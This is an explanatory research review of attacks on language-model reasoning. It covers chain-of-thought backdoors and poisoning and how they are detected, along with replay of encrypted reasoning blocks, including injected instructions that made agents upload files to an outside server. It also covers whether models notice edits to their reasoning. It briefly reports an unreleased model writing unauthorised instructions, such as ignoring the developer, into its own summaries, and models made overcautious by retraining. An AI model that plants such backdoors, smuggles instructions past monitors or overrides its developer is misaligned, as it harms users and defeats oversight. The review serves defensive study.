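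The published examples vary in subtlety. In one from *ShadowCoT* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), Sarah has 12 apples, gives away 4 and buys 3 more. The reasoning trace correctly reaches 8, then adds 4 instead of 3 and answers 12, which someone skimming could miss. Another trace gives Napoleon's birth year as 1779 and concludes that he was born before 1776. A program that checked each step would catch the errors in both traces, but it would probably miss a false claim about a supplier's habits.

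### Associative, passive and active attacks

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning*, a survey published by the Association for Computational Linguistics, classify attacks by what happens to the model's reasoning:

| Type | What happens | Usual reported success |
|---|---|---|
| Associative | The trigger produces an output directly, or makes the model answer without reasoning | About 95% |
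| Passive | The model reasons, but follows a false rule that the attacker supplied | 80% to 95% |
| Active | The model infers a flawed pattern from poisoned examples and applies it to new questions | 60% to 90% |

The survey uses the word "backdoor" broadly. Many of the attacks it classes as active change only the prompt, and some, such as Peng and colleagues' misleading openings and Cui and colleagues' altered totals, have no trigger. Most reasoning flaws trained into the model, such as ShadowCoT, are in the passive group.

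The success rates don't show which type is most dangerous, because each is the best its paper reports and the papers define success differently. Hu and colleagues also conclude that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible to active attacks, because they are better at picking up a pattern from examples. This is consistent with the finding that larger models recover better from a wrong step, since inferring a rule from examples and noticing an error are different skills, and a capable model may be good at both.

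### Three attacks compared

The attack in *Unreal Thinking* (Chang and colleagues, April 2026) uses a third-party adapter. In *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (October 2026), Imu, Nahid and colleagues built a backdoor that corrupts the reasoning before it corrupts the answer. ShadowCoT appeared earlier, in April 2025.

| | ShadowCoT | *Unreal Thinking* | *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* |
|---|---|---|---|
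| What the attacker controls | The weights and the software that runs the model | The adapter and its training data | The final training and the software that passes input to the model |
| Models | Four, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | Three, with 3 to 7 billion | Three, with 7 to 8 billion |
| Tasks | Arithmetic, algebra, formal logic, commonsense questions | Harmful requests | Arithmetic and two kinds of logical deduction |
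| What counts as success | Any wrong answer | Complying with the request | Wrong reasoning and a wrong answer, in the last stage |
| Success with the trigger | Above 85% on average, 94.4% at best | 90% to 100% | 80% to 100% |
| Behaviour without it | Accuracy of 88.8%, down from 89.1%, on Mistral 7B | Complies with 0% to 3% of harmful requests | Accuracy "consistently high" |

ShadowCoT changes about 0.15% of a model's parameters. While the model runs, the attacker's software also detects the trigger, adjusts the model's activations and shifts its output probabilities. Without the adjustments to activations and outputs, the attack's success rate on Mistral 7B fell from 91.3% to 78.4%, so the altered parameters account for most of the effect.

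The accuracy figures for ShadowCoT are harder to accept. Zhao and colleagues report that the clean Mistral 7B got 92.1% of grade-school word problems right, which is surprisingly high for a model of that size and age. They count any wrong answer as a success, so if the model's real accuracy were 50%, half its answers would count as successes without any attack. However, Imu and colleagues reran ShadowCoT on two newer models and two deduction tasks and found success rates of 85% to 97.5%, so the attack seems to work.

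The backdoor also seems fairly specific to the task it was trained on. When Zhao and colleagues trained it on one task and tested it on the others, 21% to 33% of answers were wrong, compared with 8% to 14% for the clean model. They, however, describe this as considerable transfer.

Chang and colleagues provide the best example of how a customer could be fooled. Their original DeepSeek 7B model complied with 22% and 33% of the harmful requests in two benchmarks and solved 39% of grade-school word problems. With the corrupt adapter but no trigger, it complied with 0% and 2% of the requests and solved 51% of the problems. A customer who compared the two would conclude that the adapter made the model safer and better at mathematics. The other two models got worse at mathematics, by 2 and 3 percentage points.

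The attack by Imu and colleagues has four stages. In the first, the reasoning and the answer are both correct. In the second, the reasoning omits a necessary step, and in the third it contains a false step. In the fourth, the answer is wrong too, so someone who checked only the answers would have seen nothing unusual until then. When the intended behaviour was wrong reasoning with a right answer, 70% to 100% of responses showed it, depending on the model and task.

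The model learns four separate behaviours during training, and the attacker's software counts triggers and uses hidden signals to select which behaviour the model uses. The corruption therefore doesn't spread through the model, despite the paper's title. When the team removed the hidden signals, success in the last stage fell to between 0% and 3% on one of the deduction tasks, so the weights alone would not be enough to carry out the full attack.

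The exact rates are uncertain. Judging by the percentages, each model was tested at each stage on about 30 items for two of the tasks and 70 for the third. With 30 items, a measured rate of 93% is compatible with a true rate from about 79% to 98%.

### Does the false reasoning cause the wrong answer?

In these attacks, training changes both the reasoning and the final answer, so a high success rate doesn't show that the corrupted reasoning caused the wrong answer. The trigger could affect the answer directly rather than through the reasoning.

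Some of the evidence suggests that a model's output can go wrong even when its reasoning trace does not. Chang and colleagues also tested a trigger that changed only the output. The trace stayed harmless, but the models still complied with 90% to 100% of the harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues found that some answers were wrong even though every step in the trace was right, especially on simple arithmetic. *MirageBackdoor* (2026) describes an attack designed to produce sound reasoning followed by a wrong answer. It succeeded more than 90% of the time across five models after the attacker had poisoned 5% of the training data.

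A more direct test is to corrupt only the reasoning. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The poisoned training examples had false reasoning but unaltered answers, and the problem itself served as the trigger. Given one of these problems, the model was meant to switch to an unrelated problem in its reasoning trace, on the false grounds that the two were equivalent.

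At the highest level of poisoning, 64% of traces switched, but only 14% of answers did. Even if every altered answer came from an altered trace, about four in five altered traces did not change the answer. At that level, 68% of answers were correct, compared with 73% at a level of poisoning too low to have a visible effect.

Foerster and colleagues give two explanations. The model often detected the inconsistency and returned to the original problem, much as the models tested by von Recum and colleagues recovered from edits. It also tended to revert to its normal logic at the marker that separates the reasoning from the answer. They see this as a form of robustness that comes from reasoning.

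That conclusion may not apply to subtler attacks, since declaring two unrelated problems equivalent is an obvious error. An attacker can also train the model to give the wrong answer along with the false reasoning, as Zhao and colleagues did.

In their survey, Hu and colleagues list the attack with a success rate above 80%, which seems to refer to altered traces for the pair of problems where the attack worked best. Someone who read only the survey could easily think, wrongly, that the attack changed most answers.

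### Longer reasoning, same answer

A trigger can also lengthen a model's reasoning without changing its decision, which makes the model slower and more expensive to run. In *BadThink*, Liu, Li and colleagues tested such a backdoor on six open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The trigger made reasoning traces up to 17 times as long on competition mathematics and up to 64 times as long on grade-school problems.

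The answers mostly stayed the same in the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. But in two of the smaller models, accuracy on the grade-school problems fell by more than 80%, so the attack didn't always preserve the answers as intended. A classifier based on writing style identified the altered traces with 67% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Counting tokens would probably work better, since the altered traces are so long.

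The trigger took effect in every run on the largest model. Together with Foerster and colleagues' results, this suggests that a 32-billion-parameter model can learn a reasoning backdoor as easily as a small one, but that its answers are harder to change through the reasoning alone.

### Who could plant a backdoor?

Hu and colleagues consider practical difficulty a major limit on these attacks. Many require access to the model's weights, which the developers of closed models don't give out. A very specific trigger is easier to detect, but a flexible one may not work every time. A backdoor made for one family of models rarely works in another.

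Some of the published attacks also assume more access than an attacker would need to do harm. Someone who controls the software around a model, as in ShadowCoT and the staged attack, could rewrite the answers directly. A backdoor is more useful to an attacker who can supply a file but has no access to the victim's systems afterwards. Chang et al. and Foerster et al. consider this kind of attacker, who uploads an adapter, a full model or a training dataset to a public site.

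A poisoned dataset could affect companies that never download a model, because some developers let customers fine-tune (further train) closed models on their own data. The survey lists an attack called BALD that used fine-tuning to corrupt decisions by GPT-3.5, a closed model, with a success rate above 95%. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) contrasts poisoning during training with attacks that need access at run time, for instance to intercept a user's input or change the system prompt. Imu and colleagues describe the poisoned examples in the paper's attack as keeping their original questions and correct answers, with only the reasoning false, so a company that checked its training data by confirming the answers would accept all of them.

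The three attacks compared above all used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, none of them frontier models. The results therefore apply most directly to companies that run small open models with files from strangers. They provide little evidence about how well such attacks would work on the largest models.

### Does further training remove a backdoor?

Foerster and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study of a model that behaved well until a trigger appeared. Safety training could even strengthen the hidden behaviour. The backdoor affected the model's output in general and wasn't designed to corrupt its reasoning.

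Chang and colleagues had more success with retraining. They trained their backdoored models on examples of careful reasoning about safety, without using knowledge of the trigger. Compliance with harmful requests when the trigger was present fell from at least 90% to at most 1%, and mathematical ability hardly changed. But the models became overcautious. On a test of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, refusals rose from 14–16% to 22–34%.

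This retraining could target a general behavior, because the backdoor made the models comply with requests they should refuse. No equally general training would correct a backdoor that makes a model wrong about one supplier's bank account. A company also can't count on removing a backdoor by fine-tuning a downloaded model on its own invoices. If those invoices never contain the trigger, the training is unlikely to change how the model behaves when the trigger appears.

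### Detection and repair

Consistency checks compare a model's reasoning with its answer. In the best-known one, Chain-of-Scrutiny, the model reviews its own reasoning for contradictions with the answer. Truong and Le argue that this can't work well against reasoning backdoors, because the false steps support the false answer. The method should work better against an attack like *MirageBackdoor*, where the answer contradicts the reasoning.

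The survey's preprint, *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), describes similar methods for agents. ReAgent checks whether an agent's actions match its stated thoughts, and PeerGuard has several agents check one another's reasoning. If the agent in the invoice example reasons that the account change is routine and then approves the payment, its thoughts and actions match. A second agent without the same backdoor could still object to the reasoning.

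Zhao and colleagues tested three detectors on 800 outputs from models attacked with ShadowCoT. Chain-of-Scrutiny flagged 11.3% of them, a method that rewords the prompt and checks whether the answer changes flagged 13.7%, and a filter for unnatural text flagged 10.2%. The same detectors flagged 37% to 48% of outputs from BadChain, an older attack that puts poisoned examples in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues give no false-alarm rates, so the detectors may have flagged clean outputs almost as often as ShadowCoT's.

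Imu and colleagues applied five defences to their staged attack. These are the shares of responses that still showed the behaviour the attacker wanted:

| Defence | Missing step, right answer | False step, right answer | False step, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 83% | 93% |
| ONION (filters unlikely words from the input) | 80% | 60% | 93% |
| P2P (protective training) | 75% | 80% | 93% |
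| Chain-of-Scrutiny (consistency check) | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| Critical-CoT (retraining to notice triggers) | 69% | 66% | 74% |
| W2S-Unlearning (retraining to remove backdoors) | 81% | 80% | 90% |

Chain-of-Scrutiny was the best defence overall, even though the wrong reasoning and wrong answer in the last stage should be consistent with each other. Asking a model to look again may help it notice a false step, even one that doesn't contradict the answer. The samples were probably small, so a larger test could easily rank the defences differently.

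ONION, which looks for words that make a sentence less natural, had no effect on the last stage, perhaps because the triggers were ordinary terms that fit the questions. The attacker's software also adds its hidden signal after the user has written the request, so a filter on the visible text may miss it. Because the attack adds new tokens to the model's vocabulary, a customer who has the model's files should be able to find them by comparing its vocabulary with the original model's.

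Critical-CoT is a defense in which Truong and Le retrain the model to point out possible trigger phrases and reasoning steps that don't belong, and then to answer as if they weren't there. The defender needs the model's weights but doesn't have to know the trigger or even whether there is a backdoor. Truong and Le report strong protection against both trained-in backdoors and poisoned examples, including on tasks that weren't part of the retraining, but the staged attack still produced a false step and a wrong answer 74% of the time.

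The method can also treat harmless phrases as triggers. Truong and Le say that this doesn't reduce accuracy, because the ignored phrases don't affect the logic of the problem. That is plausible for typing errors and stray symbols in a mathematics question. But in an invoice, an unusual phrase may be the only sign of fraud, and an agent trained to ignore such phrases could approve a payment that it would otherwise have questioned.

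## How is stored reasoning protected, and where has the protection failed?

When a company uses a closed model through its provider, the company's own software may have to store the model's hidden reasoning between requests. Providers encrypt the reasoning before sending it. Researchers tried to alter the encrypted blocks and failed, but they found that the largest providers would accept a genuine block in a conversation where it didn't belong. In July 2026, thousands of accounts tried to use this weakness to copy the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models.

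### Why the customer holds the reasoning

Many APIs, the interfaces through which customers' software reaches a model, keep nothing between requests, so the software sends the whole conversation again each time. The provider could instead keep an agent's reasoning trace on its own servers while the agent waits for a tool, but keeping nothing saves the cost of storage and suits customers who don't want the provider to retain their data.

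If the provider sent the trace as plain text, a competitor could train a model on it, and anyone with access to the customer's software could rewrite it. Encryption is meant to prevent both. *Thinking encryption*, an Amazon Web Services documentation page for Claude models, says the encrypted field is used to verify that Claude generated the reasoning. It tells developers to return the last turn's reasoning blocks complete and unmodified. Returning them is strictly necessary only when the model uses tools, as an agent that makes payments does.

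### How authenticated encryption works

No provider had published a detailed description of its scheme by July 2026, according to Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. The structure of the blocks suggests authenticated encryption with associated data, a standard method that hides a message and also exposes any change to it. When the model has finished a stretch of reasoning, the server computes

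(c, t) = Encrypt(k, n, r, d)

- r is the reasoning.
- k is the key, a secret number that only the provider holds.
- n is the nonce, a number that the server uses only once, so that the same reasoning looks different each time.
- d is the associated data: facts that needn't be secret but that nobody should be able to change, such as the name of the model.
- c is the ciphertext, the scrambled reasoning.
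- t is the authentication tag, a short code that depends on the key, the nonce, the ciphertext and the associated data.

The block contains n, d, c and t. When it comes back, the server recomputes the tag with its key. If the result equals t, the server decrypts c and passes the reasoning to the model. If anyone has changed any part of the block, the tags don't match and the server rejects the block.

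A toy example shows what a tag can prove. Suppose the provider's key is 37 and the tag is the last two digits of 37 times the ciphertext. On Monday, in conversation 3, the invoice agent checks a supplier that often changes banks and reasons that a new account number is routine. The ciphertext of this reasoning is 52. Since 37 × 52 = 1,924, the tag is 24.

If a fraudster changes the ciphertext to 53, the server detects the change, because 37 × 53 = 1,961 and the tag should now be 61, not 24. But if the fraudster copies the block unchanged into conversation 4, where the agent is checking a different supplier, the server multiplies 52 by 37, gets 24 again and accepts the block. The agent's reasoning now contains a statement that a new account number is routine.

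The valid tag proves that the provider made the block and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the block belongs in conversation 4, because the conversation played no part in the calculation. The provider can fix this by including the conversation number in the calculation, which is called context binding. Suppose the tag is instead the last two digits of 37 × ciphertext + 91 × conversation number, where 91 is also secret. The block made in conversation 3 then has the tag 97, but in conversation 4 the server calculates 88 and rejects the block. In a real system, the conversation's identity would be part of the associated data.

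Anyone could work out these toy keys from a few blocks. Real tags come from functions that nobody knows how to reverse, and they are usually at least 128 bits long, so a random guess has about 1 chance in 3 × 10³⁸ of being right. Even real tags don't reveal a missing block. If the software deletes the block in which the agent noted the changed account, the remaining blocks are all still valid.

### Genuine blocks in the wrong place

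The cryptographer Matthew Green came across encrypted reasoning blocks when an agent he was setting up reported a signature error. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, Green (2026) describes a weekend of experiments on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Every attempt to alter a block's encrypted content produced an error. With Anthropic's blocks, he also couldn't replace a protected field with the same field from another block.

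Green could send back unaltered old blocks in a different order, in another session, and even from another account without causing an error. OpenAI's blocks also worked with other OpenAI models, while Anthropic's models were more restrictive. He concluded that each provider was probably using a single global key for all its customers.

A global key also makes a repeated nonce more likely, because it is used for all customers' blocks. In some common schemes, a repeated nonce lets an attacker learn about both messages or forge tags. Green thought that the 12-byte nonces in Anthropic's blocks were probably a bit too short. If a server picks such nonces at random, the chance that any two of a trillion blocks share one is about 6 in a million, and with 100 trillion blocks it is about 6%.

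When a server accepts a block, it shows that the server could decrypt the block, but not that the model used the contents. Most replayed blocks had no visible effect. But in one test, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number, and when Green replayed that block from a different account, the number appeared in the reply without anyone asking for it. Green doesn't report how often replayed reasoning affected the reply.

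He made only modest claims about the danger. If the original conversation told the model not to reveal something, the model usually still withheld it after a replay. He thought the most concrete risk involved companies that put a chat window in front of a model. If their software doesn't sanitize what users type, a user might insert a stored block into the conversation, with unpredictable effects.

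Green reported his findings to both companies before publishing. OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce them. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might warn developers in its documentation. Green called this a fine decision, but advised both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts before anyone found a harmful use for them.

### Across users and models

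Panfilov and colleagues found several such uses within about two months. In early July 2026 they tested which models would use one another's reasoning, a stricter test than whether the server accepts the block. Each of six Google models used blocks from all the others. Six Anthropic models did the same, except that only Fable 5 could use blocks from Fable 5. OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models used one another's blocks and those of older models, but the older models didn't use blocks from GPT-5.6.

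This portability was probably deliberate. It lets a customer switch to a cheaper model halfway through a job, or the provider reroute a request, without losing the reasoning so far. But it meant the weakest compatible model determined how well a provider's reasoning was protected. The team gave a strong model's block to a weaker model with fewer safeguards and got it to write out the contents.

The largest test of replay across accounts used 6,708 agent sessions other people had published online. The team recovered the text of 315,320 reasoning blocks, and 4.9% of the sessions contained at least one sensitive item, such as a password or an access key. The researchers had no original traces to compare with, so they can't be sure every word was right. In a separate test on programming problems, however, the length of the recovered text was usually close to the provider's token count for the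 reasoning.

### A hidden instruction in a replayed block

To change a model's behaviour by replay, an attacker needs a block containing reasoning that is useful to them. The attacker can't write one without the key, but any customer can ask a model to reason about something, and the provider will encrypt and authenticate the result. The attacker can therefore insert any trace r* that some compatible model will write. This is a weak restriction, because few statements that would mislead an invoice agent look harmful by themselves.

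Panfilov and colleagues demonstrated this in two experiments. In one, they had an older OpenAI model reason about an instruction to send copies of certain files to an outside server. They then placed the resulting reasoning block in a new conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol and asked for a script that would add a slide to a presentation. The script added the slide and uploaded the presentation to that server, although the visible request contained nothing about uploading.

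The other experiment imitated a case that could arise in practice. Long research runs by agents are expensive, so people may want to resume a run that someone else has shared. The team inserted a poisoned block near the end of such a run. The block instructed the model to keep a log of its research methods and upload the file after every change, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so when it continued the work.

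A model has more reason to trust a replayed block than the forged passages that cause role confusion, because the block arrives through the channel reserved for genuine reasoning. A filter that scans the conversation for suspicious instructions can't read the block. In the first attack by Panfilov and colleagues, the instruction didn't appear in plain text, but the upload it caused was visible in the script. The attack therefore did leave something in plain text for a monitor to catch, contrary to their description.

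The two demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but they don't show how reliable it is. The team gives no success rates and didn't compare the hidden instruction with the same instruction in visible text. Both attacks added an action to the task instead of changing a judgement. The team didn't test anything like a block stating that this supplier's account changes are routine. Such a block would leave no stray upload to notice, but the model would also have to weigh it against the invoice and the company's instructions.

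The attacker also needs a way to insert the block, by controlling the customer's software, sharing a session that contains it or getting it past a poorly secured chat interface. Someone who controls the software could rewrite the invoice or the agent's instructions instead, but those changes would be readable in the company's logs, whereas a replayed block looks like any other block.

### Replay in practice

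Attackers have replayed encrypted reasoning blocks on a large scale. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) describes an effort to extract hidden reasoning, apparently for distillation (training one model on another's output). Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model there to transcribe it. The activity began on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users. By 28 July, when it stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

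OpenAI stressed that the operators hadn't broken its encryption. Instead, the server decrypted the blocks for them. The figures count attempts rather than successes, so it isn't known how much reasoning the operators obtained. OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people working for Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, but published no evidence.

A second disclosure concerned compaction, a feature of some services in which a model compresses a long conversation into a shorter item, also encrypted, so that work can continue. According to Mascellino (2026), in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*, the security firm Xint found that OpenAI's August fixes stopped one model's reasoning from being replayed into another but didn't cover compaction. Xint could get GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning into a compacted item, and two older models would then repeat it. OpenAI fixed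 the flaw on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000. An attacker could presumably have used the same flaw to pass a misleading reasoning step to another model, though Xint's reported tests concerned only extraction.

Nobody has publicly documented a real case in which a replayed block changed a model's decision. The July campaign was an effort to copy reasoning, and the hidden instructions were demonstrations by researchers. A real case would be hard to spot, since the victim's records would contain only an unreadable block and work that looks normal. Such cases may also be rare, because planting text in a document is a simpler way to mislead an agent and doesn't require access to the customer's software.

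### Remedies and their costs

Panfilov and colleagues discuss several ways to prevent replay. Each one gives up some of the convenience that made the blocks portable:

| Remedy | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tie each block to one account | Replay by another customer | Little, though colleagues can't resume each other's sessions from separate accounts |
| Tie each block to one conversation | Replay in a different conversation | Shortening or editing the history can invalidate later reasoning |
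| Store reasoning on the provider's servers | Copying the block itself | Storage and a more complicated API |
| Separate models | Using a weaker model to read or write blocks for a stronger one | A customer who switches models loses the reasoning |
| Revoke blocks or retire keys | Further use of blocks already in circulation | Some legitimate old sessions stop working |
| Discard reasoning after each turn | Replay in later turns | The model may have to repeat work |

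Tying blocks to an account is the cheapest, because the server already knows which account is making the request and only has to include it in the associated data. Tying them to a conversation is harder. Panfilov and colleagues propose a chain in which each block depends on the previous one:

d_(n+1) = H(user ‖ session ‖ H(τ_n ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁)

Here τ_n is the reasoning in block n, ‖ again joins items together, and the salts are extra values added to the calculation. H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes if the text changes. The result, d_(n+1), goes into the associated data of the next block. A block copied from Monday's conversation into Thursday's would then fail verification, because the user, the session or the reasoning before it would be different.

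Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that, even with the chain, an attacker could still replay an entire conversation in its original order. The formula also leaves out the visible messages, so by itself it wouldn't detect someone keeping the agent's reasoning but replacing the supplier's record returned by a tool. They separately suggest hashing the exact prompt and the whole conversation so far into the tag, which would detect the replacement. But then any edit to the history, even a harmless one, would invalidate the blocks after it.

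The conflict is worst in long jobs, where the software has to drop old material to make room. The paper's compromise is a Merkle tree, in which the provider hashes the blocks, then hashes those hashes together until a single short code is left. The provider keeps this code and can use it to check that the remaining blocks are original and in the right order, even after the software has removed others. This guarantees less than an unbroken chain, since a missing block may go unnoticed.

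Another suggestion is that the server should accept each block only once. This would stop replay completely, but it is hard to do with an API that keeps nothing between requests, because the server would need to keep a record of every block it had received. It would also reject legitimate requests, since ordinary software sends the same blocks back with each new request.

Storing the reasoning on the provider's servers and giving the customer only a random identifier would avoid much of this. Panfilov and colleagues argue that this design rules out replay altogether, but that seems too strong, because someone can copy an identifier as easily as a block. The server would still have to check that the identifier belongs to this account and conversation, though an ordinary database lookup would be enough. Customers who don't allow the provider to retain their data couldn't use the system.

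Discarding reasoning after each turn is simple, and several providers offer it. But an agent still needs its reasoning while it waits for a tool in the middle of a turn, so discarding doesn't help then, which is when a payment agent is most exposed.

None of the forms of binding protects blocks that people have already published. To protect those, the provider has to retire the old key and refuse everything made with it. Panfilov and colleagues recommend a transition period in which customers who prove that archived sessions are theirs can have them re-encrypted under the new scheme.

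### What the providers changed

Panfilov and colleagues informed the providers before publishing in August. All of them acknowledged the report, and the team could not repeat the attacks afterwards. OpenAI also banned the accounts involved in the July campaign, tightened its sign-up controls and fixed the bug that had let users decrypt a block in a different conversation.

OpenAI's newer models have stronger protections for stored reasoning. OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November, three days after it released GPT-6.2 Astra. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that GPT-6.2 ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If anyone changes an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that came after it. Older, less protected model lines can no longer read the newer models' reasoning.

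Because of this protection, later reasoning can disappear when developers replace old messages with a summary, cut down a tool's output or change a setting partway through a conversation. The model then has to think again, which takes more tokens, money and time, and its answer may be worse. OpenAI advises developers to add to the history rather than rewrite it, and to shorten it with its own compaction function, which preserves the reasoning that follows.

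In OpenAI's tests, AI models that adapted to the target's replies tried to extract its reasoning. When they sought the reasoning behind an earlier question, they succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original defences and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For the reasoning behind the current question, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Context binding can't account for all of this improvement, since extracting the current question's reasoning doesn't require moving a block. OpenAI had also trained the model to refuse such requests and added classifiers to detect extraction attempts and leaked reasoning.

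These tests measure whether reasoning can be stolen, not whether it can be used to manipulate a model. A block can mislead a model without the model revealing anything, so refusals and leak detectors won't stop it. Context binding and the separation between model lines should stop it, because they keep a misplaced block from reaching the model, but OpenAI's figures don't include a test of this.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. According to 日本時事新聞, these methods include a two-stage classifier that mistakenly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. For its newest models, Anthropic also checks that the context before a returned block hasn't changed, which is more relevant to preventing tampering.

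### When the reasoning was already wrong

Encryption protects reasoning only after the model has written it. Even perfect context binding wouldn't protect the invoice agent from planted text or a reasoning backdoor, because the model writes the bad step itself. If planted text in the invoice leads the model to conclude that the supplier's new account is routine, the provider encrypts that conclusion, binds it to the right conversation and adds a valid tag.

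This can happen without an outside attacker. Mascellino cites a September report in which OpenAI described training an unreleased model. In rare cases, the model wrote unauthorised instructions into its own compaction summaries, including one that told it to ignore messages from the developer. A tag on such a summary would correctly confirm that the model wrote it.

Encryption can make a corrupted step harder to find, because the customer can't read the block that contains it. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it, because it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Panfilov and colleagues also think it would be safer to let users read the raw reasoning, partly because they found summaries that misrepresented it. They suggest that providers consider disabling encryption for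 older models, whose reasoning is presumably worth less to competitors.

Context binding does help with cleaning up after an attack. Without it, a company that found the planted text and deleted it from the conversation could still send back the reasoning the text had produced, and the agent would go on treating the account change as routine. Under OpenAI's new rule, deleting the text also discards the reasoning that followed, so the agent has to judge the invoice again.

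## Can a model tell that its own reasoning has been edited?

A model could still notice a forged step that gets past the provider's checks, but open reasoning models seldom do unless the step is absurd. Some frontier models do better, especially after a warning. The ability to notice edits would help against attackers, but it causes trouble for developers who edit traces to test and steer their models.

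### Warned and unwarned models

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested four open reasoning models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking. The questions came from GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students. Across their experiments the team made six kinds of edit:

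- insert one irrelevant sentence
- delete one step
- delete the second half of the trace
- paraphrase one step
- paraphrase the whole trace
- replace the trace with another model's trace for the same problem

Half of the traces in the detection test were edited. A model that guessed at random would be right 50% of the time, and so would a model that never reported an edit.

In one condition, each model received a finished trace as its own reasoning, with a warning that someone might have changed it, and judged whether anyone had. Accuracy was usually only slightly above 50%, and often the difference could have been chance. Even when the second half of the trace was missing, most results on GPQA and MMLU-Pro were not significantly better than guessing. The models did best on the irrelevant sentence and on the AIME problems. But there were only 30 AIME problems, so the margin of error is about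 18 points either way, compared with 7 points for the 200 MMLU-Pro questions.

In another condition, the models received the first half of a trace and continued it, noting any sign of tampering as they went. They mostly did no better than with finished traces, and sometimes scored below 50%. Napa and colleagues suggest that models follow instructions less reliably inside their reasoning than in their answers. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), in a study published by METR, fine-tuned four reasoning models on small sets of examples in which the reasoning followed instructions. On unfamiliar tasks, the share of instructions the models followed in their reasoning rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. Such training might make a model more likely to report an edit it had noticed, but it wouldn't necessarily help it notice more edits.

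In Napa and colleagues' early experiments, models that had received no warning did not comment when half of a reasoning trace was missing or the trace had been replaced, so their detection accuracy was at chance. An attacker would normally face an unwarned model. But a model asked only for an answer has little reason to mention anything else, so its silence is weak evidence that it noticed nothing.

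### Which edits stand out

The team also told the models what kind of edit had been made and asked them to find it. On MMLU-Pro, the models located an irrelevant inserted sentence between 42.5% (GPT-OSS-120B) and 89.5% (Qwen3) of the time. When a step had been deleted or paraphrased, every model's accuracy was in the low single digits.

The inserted sentence was about the Amazon rainforest, while the surrounding reasoning was about subjects such as chemistry or statistics. When the team instead inserted a relevant sentence that didn't follow from the previous step, detection accuracy in half-finished traces fell well below 50%. This is odd, because a model that never reported an edit would score 50%. Either the models suspected clean traces more often than edited ones, or the scoring program counted replies without a readable verdict as wrong.

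Kimi K2.5 detected some edits by noticing a break in the trace's pattern. It found one deletion because the trace went through the answer options in order but skipped option H. It found a paraphrase because the analysis of all the other options used the phrase "This means" and the altered one didn't. Both traces were unusually regular, which made a small irregularity easy to see.

Some of the hardest edits to find are also harmful, such as the paraphrases that lowered accuracy in the experiments by von Recum and colleagues.

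In an informal study from November 2025, *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering*, Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues had already found that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B rarely flagged edits to their reasoning on math problems. According to Napa and colleagues, the models in that study were more likely to notice edits that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision. This is mildly encouraging for the invoice example, where the altered step contradicts the company's instructions.

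### A model's own traces and other models' traces

When Napa and colleagues repeated the finished-trace test with traces from other models, they found no significant difference on MMLU-Pro from the results with models' own traces. Some models scored slightly higher on traces they hadn't written. If models relied on recognising their own reasoning, they should have detected edits to it more easily. The team concludes that detection depends on a general ability to spot abnormal reasoning and that self-recognition plays no part.

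The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The comparison used only two edits, the rainforest sentence and the missing half, and a reader could spot either without knowing the author. A paraphrase would have tested self-recognition better, because it changes little except the style. The replaced traces are also relevant to self-recognition, and the models did at best modestly better than chance on those too.

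Models may still respond differently to their own text without being able to report it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five models read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Each model was less uncertain about the next token when it read its own text than when it read any other model's. The effect was close to zero in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. A base model, which hadn't been trained to act as an assistant, didn't show the effect.

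### Surprise without an alarm

Cetoli (2026) studied the gap between a model's internal reaction and what it writes in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*. While 19 open models answered simple factual questions, software replaced every "the" in their answers with an unrelated word, such as "canoe". This changes the answer instead of the reasoning trace, but in both cases the model continues from the altered text.

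Cetoli measured the models' surprisal, which for each token is

s = −ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to that token. A token with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of 1% has 4.6. In the eight tokens after each swap, average surprisal was higher than in an untouched answer for all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54. But the share of answers that remarked on an odd word ranged from 1% to 46%, and fewer than one in 1,000 stated that a word had been swapped. The model with the largest rise in surprisal, gpt-oss-20b, remarked on the odd word only 13% of the time.

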